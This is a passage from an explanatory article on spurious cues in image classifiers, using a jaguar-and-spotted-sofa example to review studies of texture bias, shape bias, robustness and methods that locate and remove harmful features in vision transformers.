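false-alarm gap = P(yes | no object, cue) − P(yes | no object, no cue)

When asked whether a picture showed a fire hydrant, Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. Among pictures without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, recognised 88.0% of objects in a set of everyday scenes when cues were present and 67.6% when they were missing.

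Those gaps are closer to a worst case than to an average, because the researchers tried many cues for each object and reported the one with the largest effect. The models' language network might also add associations of its own, but Hosseini and colleagues found spurious biases in the output of the vision network alone.

How often a cue fails matters as much as how badly. If relying on it adds g points of accuracy when it holds and costs l points when it fails, and it fails in a fraction q of pictures, the average benefit is

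(1 − q)g − ql

which is positive only if q is below g/(g + l). A forest cue that adds 3 points and costs 20 is worth using if it fails in fewer than 13% of pictures. It might therefore suit an archive that resembles the training data, but not a set of camera traps on another continent. The sum treats all errors alike, and a user may care far more about a missed jaguar than a mislabelled sofa.

### Four cues for one jaguar

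The four criteria give a different result for each of the jaguar's cues. The entries below follow from the animals' appearance and the arguments above, not from tests on a ViT.

| Cue | Belongs to the animal | Adds information | Holds in new settings | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringed spots | Yes | A lot against leopards, little against sofas | On cats, but not on fabric | Misses black jaguars, accepts prints |
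| Coat colour | Yes | Little against leopards, more against snow leopards | Varies with light and with black coats | Costs little if the pattern is visible |
| Body outline | Yes | A lot against sofas, little against leopards | Mostly, if the body is in view | Misses half-hidden animals |
| Forest background | No | Some, if the species' habitats differ in the photographs | No | Misses zoo animals, accepts other forest cats |

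The forest is the cue most likely to be a harmful bias, though it can add information. The outline is the safest of the four cues, but a network that used only the outline would confuse the spotted cats with one another.

It is hard to judge whether a bias towards rosettes is needed or harmful. Rosettes are almost indispensable for telling a jaguar from a leopard, because without them the network would have to depend on small differences in build or on the background.

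Rosettes can't be a requirement for "jaguar", because a black jaguar's coat is so dark that they are visible only faintly, in good light. In the invented dataset of 10,000 pictures used earlier, a cat outline without spots had only a 2% probability of "jaguar". A network whose weights reflected that probability would miss nearly every black jaguar. Lowering the weight on rosettes would help it recognise the animal as a big cat, but telling a black jaguar from a black leopard may still depend on the faint pattern.

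The printed sofa has the opposite problem. It shows the pattern and no animal, and the same invented dataset gave such an object a 73% probability of "jaguar". If the network adds a fixed amount to the jaguar logit for rosettes,

a × rosettes

the sofa receives the full amount. If the amount depends on a cat's body as well,

a × rosettes × cat body

the sofa receives nothing, and the evidence that separates a jaguar from a leopard is unchanged. So the same rosettes support a useful rule, "of the spotted cats, this one is a jaguar", and a harmful one, "anything with rosettes is a jaguar".

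The published definitions classify rosettes differently. Singla and Feizi would call them core, since they belong to the animal. Neuhaus and colleagues start from any feature that often accompanies a class, as long as some objects of that class lack it and some pictures show it without the object. Rosettes fit that description, and if they alone trigger "jaguar", they also meet the test for a harmful feature. Rosettes are part of a jaguar, but they are not enough to identify one, because a sofa can have them too.

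### When texture is the signal

Images in some fields have hardly any outline to use. A slide of bowel tissue or a close-up of cloth has no single object in it, and its class depends on fine patterns spread across the picture. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in several such fields, including histopathology (the microscopic study of diseased tissue), textiles and ground terrain.

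Researchers rewrote each colour channel of a picture as a sum of waves, from broad shading to fine detail. They then removed one component at a time from the test pictures to measure how much a trained network depended on it. The lowest component, which is the average value of each channel, accounted for 28 percentage points of ResNet-50's accuracy on terrain and 24 on bowel tissue.

The task does not seem to need this component, even though the networks relied on it so heavily. When the researchers removed low frequencies from the training pictures too and trained new networks, accuracy rose by as much as 10%. On bowel tissue, ResNet-50 improved from 84% to 88%, and the new networks used a wider range of frequencies. The broad shading had apparently kept the original networks from learning the more informative fine detail, which is consistent with gradient starvation. Two small ViTs gave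 similar results.

The low frequencies were also easily disrupted. Artificial fog, which mainly alters broad shading, cut the accuracy of the original networks by as much as 70%. Training without low frequencies recovered up to 40%. Blur had mixed effects on the retrained networks, because they depended more on the fine detail that blur removes.

Large pretrained ViTs responded differently when Şirin and colleagues removed low frequencies from terrain images. DINOv2's accuracy rose by up to 1.5%, its larger successor DINOv3 stayed level at first, and CLIP's accuracy fell sharply. They take this drop as a sign that CLIP depends heavily on low frequencies. But they trained only a linear layer on top of each frozen network, so CLIP could not learn new features from pictures that looked unlike its training data.

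These results complicate the finding by Burgert and colleagues that CNNs depended heavily on colour in most medical datasets. Their test measures what the trained networks used, and a network trained differently might use something better. The two studies are compatible, since removing a channel's average leaves local colour differences intact. Şirin and colleagues also found that treating brightness or colour alone wasn't enough to remove the shortcut.

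For satellite and galaxy images, where both shape and texture matter, removing low frequencies, which carry broad shading, lowered accuracy by about 1% on ordinary images and raised it by 3 to 7% on corrupted ones. Broad shading was therefore useful for these tasks, but whether to keep it depends on how often the images will be foggy or blurred.

### Does more shape bias make a network more robust?

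Many researchers have treated texture bias as a defect to train away. This view gained support when Geirhos and colleagues trained a CNN on stylised images, which increased its shape bias and also made it more robust to noise, blur and similar damage. If the stronger shape bias caused the robustness gain, any method that increased shape bias should also improve robustness.

Comparisons between different networks also seem to link shape bias to robustness, but the link may come from the networks' size, design or training, because newer and larger networks tend to do better on both measures. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) reports each network's shape bias and a robustness score, which averages how well the network coped with altered contrast, filtering and noise. VGG11, an old CNN, had a shape bias of 10.5% and a robustness score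 of 0.505, while Swin-L, a large ViT, had 36.3% and 0.749. But ConvNeXt-L was more robust than Swin-L with a slightly lower shape bias, and ResNeXt101 had the highest shape bias of these networks, 43.0%, with a robustness score of only 0.680.

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects by raising shape bias in another way. They trained a ResNet-18 CNN on 20 ImageNet classes, adding either stylised pictures or edge maps, which keep outlines but discard texture. They also tried randomising style inside the network during training. They tested the networks on pictures with conflicting cues and on pictures cut into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled.

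| Added training | Shape answers on 400 conflicting pictures | Accuracy on shuffled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 67.2% |
| Stylised pictures | 144 | 38.5% |
| Edge maps | 155 | 34.1% |
| Edge maps and random styles | 193 | 28.4% |

By both measures, training on edge maps made the CNN depend on shape at least as much as training on stylised pictures did, but only the stylised pictures considerably improved its performance on damaged images. The most robust network was trained on stylised edge maps blended with the original photographs, which put texture back and sharply reduced shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylising helps because it exposes the network to varied pictures, and that the extra shape bias is a by-product.

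Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that were trained differently. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose. On ImageNet-A, a collection of naturally difficult photographs, only networks with a strong texture bias improved significantly. A strong texture bias didn't guarantee success, though, since the network with the lowest shape bias (13%) did 10.4% worse on ImageNet-A than the best network (17%).

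Gavrikov and Keuper found that none of the biases they measured, including shape bias, could predict performance across all their tests. Networks trained to resist malicious changes often followed a different pattern from the rest, so a correlation within one group could vanish or reverse in another.

The evidence against a general rule is therefore strong for CNNs, because both studies changed only the training, not the design. For ViTs, Borji's test on images stripped of texture adds only weak evidence. The share of normal accuracy that the small ViT kept on these images was 8 to 11 percentage points lower than the CNN's.

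Shape still helps when a change in the pictures destroys texture but preserves outlines, as in many cartoons and paintings, provided that outlines can separate the classes. In medicine they often can't, and Burgert and colleagues cite a warning from work on skin lesions that pushing networks towards shape may be counterproductive. The same limit applies to the spotted cats, whose outlines are similar.

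## Can a harmful bias be found and removed without losing the useful ones?

Training a network to favour shape changes how it treats every class, but an edit to an already trained network can be far smaller. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes an edit that targets graffiti, a cue that pushes a supervised ViT towards predicting "freight car".

The researchers studied seven ImageNet classes for which Neuhaus and colleagues had reported harmful cues. For each class, they traced the circuit of a single photograph containing the cue and identified the feature that responded to it. In the freight-car circuit, a "freight car" feature in layer 10 received input from layer 9 features for graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers ablated the graffiti feature and kept the container and wheel features, then ablated one feature for each of the other six classes.

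They measured the effect with the AUC (area under the curve), which Neuhaus and colleagues had used to compare real examples with cue-only photographs. Suppose three freight cars get "freight car" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two painted walls get 0.6 and 0.2. The freight car has the higher probability in five of the six possible car–wall pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

| Supervised ViT | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
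|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| One feature ablated per class | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

After the edit, the cue-only photograph won 9.6% of comparisons, down about a third from 14.6%. This is a good result for an edit that uses one photograph per class. SpuFix, Neuhaus and colleagues' repair, uses all the training pictures of a class. It splits the class's logit into contributions from several directions in the last layer and subtracts the harmful one whenever it is positive. The researchers treat its result as an upper bound, though another edit could beat it.

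The AUC depends only on how the network ranks the pictures against one another. If the network gave every freight car a "freight car" probability of 0.99 and every painted wall 0.90, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but the network would still label every wall "freight car". A higher AUC therefore means that the network more often ranks freight cars above walls, but it doesn't show how many wrong labels have been corrected.

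SpuFix changes the logit of one class, whereas ablating a feature in layer 9 removes it from everything the later layers compute, including the logits of classes for which graffiti may be useful evidence. The small drop in accuracy suggests that this did little harm on average.

### Looking for harmful cues in the weights

The freight-car experiment began with a list of cues known to be harmful. In *“World Knowledge” in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) try to find such cues without a list. They adapt the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a tool from language-model research, to ViTs.

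A sparse autoencoder copies the contents of one layer, while a CLT imitates the computation of the MLPs. If x(l) is the input to the MLP in layer l, the CLT computes a few active features z(l) and uses them to predict the MLP outputs:

z(l) = φ(W(enc, l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σ W(dec, l′→l) z(l′)

The function φ keeps only a few features active. The sum covers layer l and all earlier layers, so a feature from layer 3 can contribute directly to the predicted output of layer 9. Training makes ŷ(l) close to the true output in every layer.

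The activations z depend on the picture, but the weight matrices don't. The researchers can therefore read the strength of a link between two features from the weights, without running the network on a large dataset. They take everything that feature s writes to the layers between s and t, add it up, and calculate its dot product with the vector that activates feature t:

w(s→t) = (Σ W(dec) of s) · (W(enc) of t)

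Some strong links join features that almost never occur together, so Chen and colleagues multiply each link's strength, w, by the share of cases in which both features are active. A link of strength 2 between features that are active together in 30% of cases gets 0.6, while a link of strength 5 gets 0.05 if its features are active together in only 1% of cases.

These adjusted weights identify features that matter for classification. Ablating the ten features with the highest weights for each of 50 ImageNet classes lowered the accuracy of a supervised ViT from 70% to 44%, and that of CLIP from 60% to 22%. Ablating random features lowered the supervised ViT's accuracy only to 66%.

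To find a harmful cue, Chen and colleagues start from the feature with the most influence on the class's logit. They examine the features that feed it and count how often each is active alongside it in photographs of the class. They call a feature causal if it has a high weight and is often present, non-discriminative if it is often present but has a low weight, and spurious if it has a high weight but is rarely present.

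In a ViT-B/16, the rule flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", the same cues that Neuhaus and colleagues found. The rule found them unaided, which is encouraging, but two classes with known answers can't show how often it would miss a harmful cue or flag a harmless one.

The jaguar shows how both could happen. The shares and weights below are invented, and the third column follows from the rule.

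| Cue | Share of jaguar photographs | Weight | Result of the rule | Belongs to the animal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosettes | 95% | High | Causal | Yes |
| Forest background | 80% | High | Causal | No |
| Cat's face | 85% | Low | Non-discriminative | Yes |
| Faint rosettes on a black coat | 3% | High | Spurious | Yes |
| Time stamp from a camera trap | 3% | High | Spurious | No |

The rule handles the time stamp correctly because, like graffiti on freight cars, it is absent from most images of the class. But the rule treats a forest that appears in nearly every jaguar photograph as causal, so an edit based on the rule would leave it in place. The same edit would remove the feature for faint rosettes, which a ViT may need to tell a black jaguar from a black leopard.

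Chen and colleagues try to avoid the first mistake by combining photographs from ImageNet, LVIS and Visual Genome. This helps if jaguars appear in zoos in one collection and in forests in another. But all three contain photographs that people posted online, so they may share the same biases.

Examining the dataset directly could reveal the link between jaguars and forest. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses sparse autoencoder features to list the concepts in a dataset, sort them by their relevance to each class and measure how often they appear. It recovered the known link between birds and backgrounds in a standard test set, and found objects in ImageNet that often accompany a class but that nobody had annotated. Such a list would show that most jaguar pictures contain trees, but not whether a particular ViT relies on them.

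### Removing one patch at a time

Another way to detect a harmful cue is to check whether the evidence for a label comes from the object at all. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, do this by deleting patches. A ViT accepts a sequence of any length, so the researchers can drop a patch completely instead of painting over it, which avoids adding a grey square that might itself affect the answer. The influence of patch k is the drop in the probability of the correct class:

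influence(k) = p(all 196 patches) − p(all except k)

ImageNet's validation images have hand-drawn boxes around the objects, which Kang and colleagues use to calculate two ratios. The average index divides the mean influence of patches outside the box by the mean influence of those inside. The maximum index divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside, so a value above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box. For example, if deleting the most influential forest patch lowers the probability of "jaguar" by 0.06, and deleting the most influential patch of the cat lowers it by 0.04, the maximum index is 1.5.

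The researchers left out 11,221 pictures in which the box covered almost the whole picture. They compared three ViT-B/16 networks: a supervised one, DINO, and MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches. All three classified 26,317 of the remaining pictures correctly, and at least one misclassified each of the other 12,458.

| Mean index | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, all three correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
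| Maximum, at least one wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Average, all three correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Average, at least one wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

On pictures that all three networks classified correctly, DINO depended least on patches outside the box. The networks share a design, so the difference comes from training.

Kang and colleagues also conclude that networks depend more on irrelevant cues when they make mistakes. The maximum index fits this, since it is higher overall on misclassified pictures, but the average index is lower on those pictures for both the supervised ViT and MAE. For these two networks, the maximum index is also lower on misclassified pictures when the object covers more than 80 patches, so its higher overall value comes mainly from small objects.

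Small objects also dominate the highest-scoring classes, which include the space bar, the puck and the ping-pong ball. Some of these objects fit into a single patch, so a network may need to infer them from a keyboard or a table. The researchers found other causes of high scores, including watermarks, people in sports photographs, and boxes that covered only a few plants in a field of rapeseed. They therefore treat the index as a measure of how much a network depends on the region outside the box, which is only a proxy for its dependence on spurious cues.

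Deleting one patch at a time could easily fail to reveal that the network relies on the forest to recognise the jaguar. If 120 patches show leaves and one is removed, the other 119 still carry nearly the same information, so each patch seems unimportant on its own. The rosettes lie inside the box, so the index counts them as proper evidence, even if the network would be just as likely to label a sofa with rosettes a jaguar.

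### Waterbirds on land

Most tests of bias removal use Waterbirds, a set of images that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A classifier trained on them tends to classify birds by the background, and usually does worst on waterbirds shown on land.

Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of a CLIP ViT-B/32 and used their transcoder to find one circuit for pictures with water and one for pictures with land. They ablated the features that appeared in only one circuit, assuming that these identify the background and that the shared features identify the bird. Because they chose the features this way, the experiment doesn't test their rule about high weights and rare cues.

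| Edit | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| SpLiCE | 97% | 60% |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 95% | 71% |

(SpLiCE edits only the final representation, and a person has to choose the concepts to remove, such as "bamboo" and "forest".)

Accuracy rose by 23 percentage points on the worst group and fell by 3 on the other. But the table covers only two of the four groups, both with land in the background, and an edit that only made the network more likely to answer "waterbird" would produce the same pattern. The random edit seems to have shifted answers towards "landbird". Testing landbirds on water would distinguish the two explanations, since accuracy on them should rise if the edit removed the background cue and fall if it only favoured "waterbird".

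The assumption about the two circuits is also doubtful. Since nearly all the waterbirds in the training pictures are shown against water, a feature for a duck's bill might appear only in the water circuit. The edit would then remove that feature along with the features for waves, unless the researchers balanced the types of bird across backgrounds before tracing the circuits.

*Inside the Visual Mind* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ViSAE, a toolbox that edits named concepts instead. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a CLIP ViT with 64,000 pictures chosen to cover many concepts, and matched the features to a vocabulary of 16,000 terms. One feature in layer 6 was named "dotted fur", which makes it an obvious one to edit for anyone who wants to change how the model responds to spotted coats.

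In the worked example, the network classified a waterbird on land as a landbird with 54% confidence. The strongest concepts were "bird" (7.09), "water" (3.90), "tree" (2.53) and "rock" (2.46). Raising "tree" and "rock" to 5 increased the confidence in "landbird" to 94%. Setting both to zero changed the answer to "waterbird", with 89% confidence. These edits show the two concepts influence the answer. But "water" stayed at 3.90 throughout, so the corrected answer may still depend partly on a background cue that happens to favour the right label.

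*Inside the Visual Mind* reports that concept editing improved accuracy on the worst group by 48.2%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the transcoder's gain, which appears half as large. Both studies edit a CLIP ViT and use the same worst group, but the 48.2% is reported without a starting accuracy and could mean percentage points or a relative gain. If the network started from 48%, as Chen and colleagues' did, a gain in percentage points would bring it to 96%, while a relative gain would bring it to 71%, the same as the transcoder's result.

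#### Heads, layers and pictures

Ablating whole attention heads is a coarser approach. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt labelled CLIP's heads with text descriptions, then replaced the outputs of heads associated with places with their averages. Accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group rose from 48% to 73%. The similarity to the transcoder's figures is a coincidence, because this network was a larger CLIP ViT that classified birds by comparing pictures with text, without a trained linear layer. Balasubramanian and colleagues applied the same idea to ViTs other than CLIP. Because one head can carry several properties, ablating it may remove useful ones too.

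The middle layers seem to be the best place for an edit. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that suppressing selected features improved results on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, with the largest effects in those layers. This fits what the circuits show. Early features for colours and lines are used for almost every class, and by the last layers the background may already have contributed to the features for the label.

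The same study also defended CLIP against typographic attacks, in which a written word placed on an object changes the predicted label. Żukowska and colleagues traced circuits behind such attacks and used circuits to steer a network away from harmful behaviour. Reliance on written words is easier to remove than reliance on rosettes, because few ImageNet classes need written words.

*No Training Wheels* (2025) avoids having to name a feature. It compares two groups within one class, takes the difference between their average activations, and subtracts it when the network runs:

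v = mean(majority group) − mean(minority group)

x′ = x − v

If the majority group is jaguars in forests and the minority group is jaguars in zoos, v should point roughly from zoo to forest. It would also contain anything else that differs between the groups, such as distance or lighting. If the groups are ordinary jaguars and black jaguars, v would contain the visible rosettes, and subtracting it would damage the cue that separates jaguars from leopards. The method doesn't separate harmful differences from useful ones, so what it removes depends on which groups are chosen.

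*SegDebias* (2025) edits the image without changing CLIP's weights. It outlines the target object, then adjusts the background until the background is equally similar to every candidate label. It had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA than other methods that don't require retraining. The method suits misleading backgrounds, such as a forest behind a jaguar, but it wouldn't help with a spotted sofa, because the misleading spots are on the object itself.

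### Changing the training pictures

Retraining can reduce a network's reliance on a cue even when no one has located that cue inside the network. Geirhos and colleagues repainted their training pictures so that texture no longer helped to identify the class, but their CNN's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 16 percentage points. Repainting would also remove most of the evidence that distinguishes the spotted cats from one another.

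Naseer and colleagues tried to keep both shape and texture cues in a ViT. They added a second token beside the class token and trained it to match the outputs of a CNN trained on stylised pictures, while the class token continued to learn from the labels. The network could then hold a shape-based summary alongside the ordinary one, but it still needs a way to choose between them when they indicate different classes.

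Li, Yu and colleagues, who had trained separate CNNs for shape and texture, also trained single networks on both cues by giving each mixed picture a divided label:

label = γ × shape class + (1 − γ) × texture class

If γ is 0.8, a sofa with jaguar fur counts as 80% "studio couch" and 20% "jaguar". The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match those shares, so the network learns to favour "studio couch" while still treating the fur as evidence for "jaguar". This training raised the accuracy of ResNet-152, a large CNN, by 1.2 percentage points on ImageNet and by 11.1 on stylised pictures. Training can therefore reduce a CNN's dependence on texture without lowering its accuracy, as long as texture still counts as evidence.

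Colour jitter, which randomly shifts the colours of training images, is a milder change. It didn't lower the average accuracy of Hermann and colleagues' CNN, but it could still reduce accuracy on classes that depend on colour, such as lemons.

#### Spotted sofas as counterexamples

Counterexamples target one association directly. Adding 400 spotted sofas to the invented dataset corrected the sofa error but also made the classifier less confident about real jaguars, because it could only add up the two cues.

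A network that can combine spots and outline can avoid this problem. The invented dataset has 760 jaguars and 18 other animals with both, and the sofas don't change those numbers, so the right probability of a jaguar in such a picture is still 760/778, or 98%. Among pictures with spots but no outline, there are 190 jaguars, 72 other objects and 400 sofas, so the right probability is 190/662, or 29%.

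A network with only these two cues would now label all 190 jaguars without a visible outline "not jaguar". Leaves may be hiding most of their bodies. To classify them correctly, the network would need another cue that separates a half-hidden jaguar from a sofa, such as whiskers, cushion seams or the way the fur lies. Counterexamples work best when the pictures contain such a cue and the network has enough capacity to learn it.

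If collecting new pictures is impractical, researchers can give more weight to the awkward ones they have. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land, so they hardly affect an average loss. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

loss = max over groups of (average loss in the group)

A network can't lower this loss by ignoring a small group. But someone must first know which cue is harmful and label the training pictures for it. A small group may also have so few examples that the network memorises them instead of learning what the birds have in common.

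### When one cue replaces another

When one cue is suppressed, a model can reduce its remaining errors by relying on other cues, and the next best cue may also be a shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that methods intended to reduce dependence on one shortcut often increased dependence on another. They tested this on two datasets they built, a set of car pictures in which both the background and a second object were misleading cues, and a version of ImageNet with added watermarks. The watermarks affected nearly every modern network they tested, whatever its design or training.

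In the earlier example with jaguars and leopards, the forest never changed the best guess as long as the network could use the rosettes. If training meant to fix the sofa error makes the rosettes useless, the information that the forest adds rises from 0.105 to 0.278 bits, and every guess depends entirely on the background. Accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and the new bias is worse than the one the training was meant to remove.

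Side effects can also appear in properties that seem unrelated. In *ImageNet-X* (2022), Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues annotated ImageNet's validation pictures with 16 factors that might cause mistakes, including pose, background, colour and lighting. Training with colour jitter made networks more robust to unusual colours and brightness, but less robust to unusual poses. The result isn't specific to ViTs, and its cause is uncertain. A network that can't rely as much on colour may give more weight to the outline, which changes when an animal curls up or turns towards the camera.

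Researchers therefore need to test a repair on cues it wasn't meant to change. If they blur the coats in training and then test only on printed sofas, they will see the improvement but miss any change in how much the model relies on the forest.

### What would a successful repair of "jaguar" look like?

None of these experiments involved separating a cat's coat from the same pattern on fabric. This is harder than the graffiti case because the network has to keep the cue for one comparison and discount it for another.

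Suppose, for example, that rosettes add 4 to the jaguar logit and 1 to the leopard logit. One edit removes the rosette feature, while another lowers both logits by 2 whenever the feature is active.

| Logits | Sofa: couch, jaguar, leopard | Jaguar photograph: couch, jaguar, leopard |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6, 7, 4 | 1, 12, 9 |
| Rosette feature removed | 6, 3, 3 | 1, 8, 8 |
| Both cats lowered by 2 | 6, 5, 2 | 1, 10, 7 |

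Both edits correct the sofa's classification. The first leaves the two cats tied, while the second preserves the jaguar's lead of 3. The second edit works here because the image of the real cat contains plenty of other evidence against "couch". An image of a half-hidden jaguar on a dark branch might not, so the edit could fail there.

The damage from the first edit would barely change ImageNet accuracy. The validation set has 50 pictures of each class. If a network that had recognised every jaguar and leopard could only guess between them after the edit, it would get about 50 of those 100 pictures wrong. Its accuracy over all 50,000 pictures would fall by 0.1 percentage points, the same drop as in the freight-car experiment.

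The test should therefore include both misleading pictures and real cats. On pictures of sofas, coats and bags with spotted prints, the edited network should give the label "jaguar" less often. These prints should not have been used to design the edit, and each object should also appear in a plain version. On real cats, the network should distinguish jaguars from leopards as accurately as before, and the gap between their logits should stay the same. A smaller gap would show that the distinction had weakened, even if the labels had not yet changed.

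The cat photographs should include black jaguars, partly hidden animals and both species against unfamiliar backgrounds. Otherwise, a network that had switched from relying on rosettes to relying on forest backgrounds could pass the test. A random edit of the same size would be a useful comparison, as it was on Waterbirds.

Fifty photographs per species are too few to show that an edit did not reduce accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the standard error with 50 photographs is about 4 percentage points, so a real drop of 5 points could go unnoticed. It takes about 900 photographs per species to reduce the standard error to 1 point. Researchers can manage with fewer if they run the original and the edited network on the same photographs and count only the answers that change.
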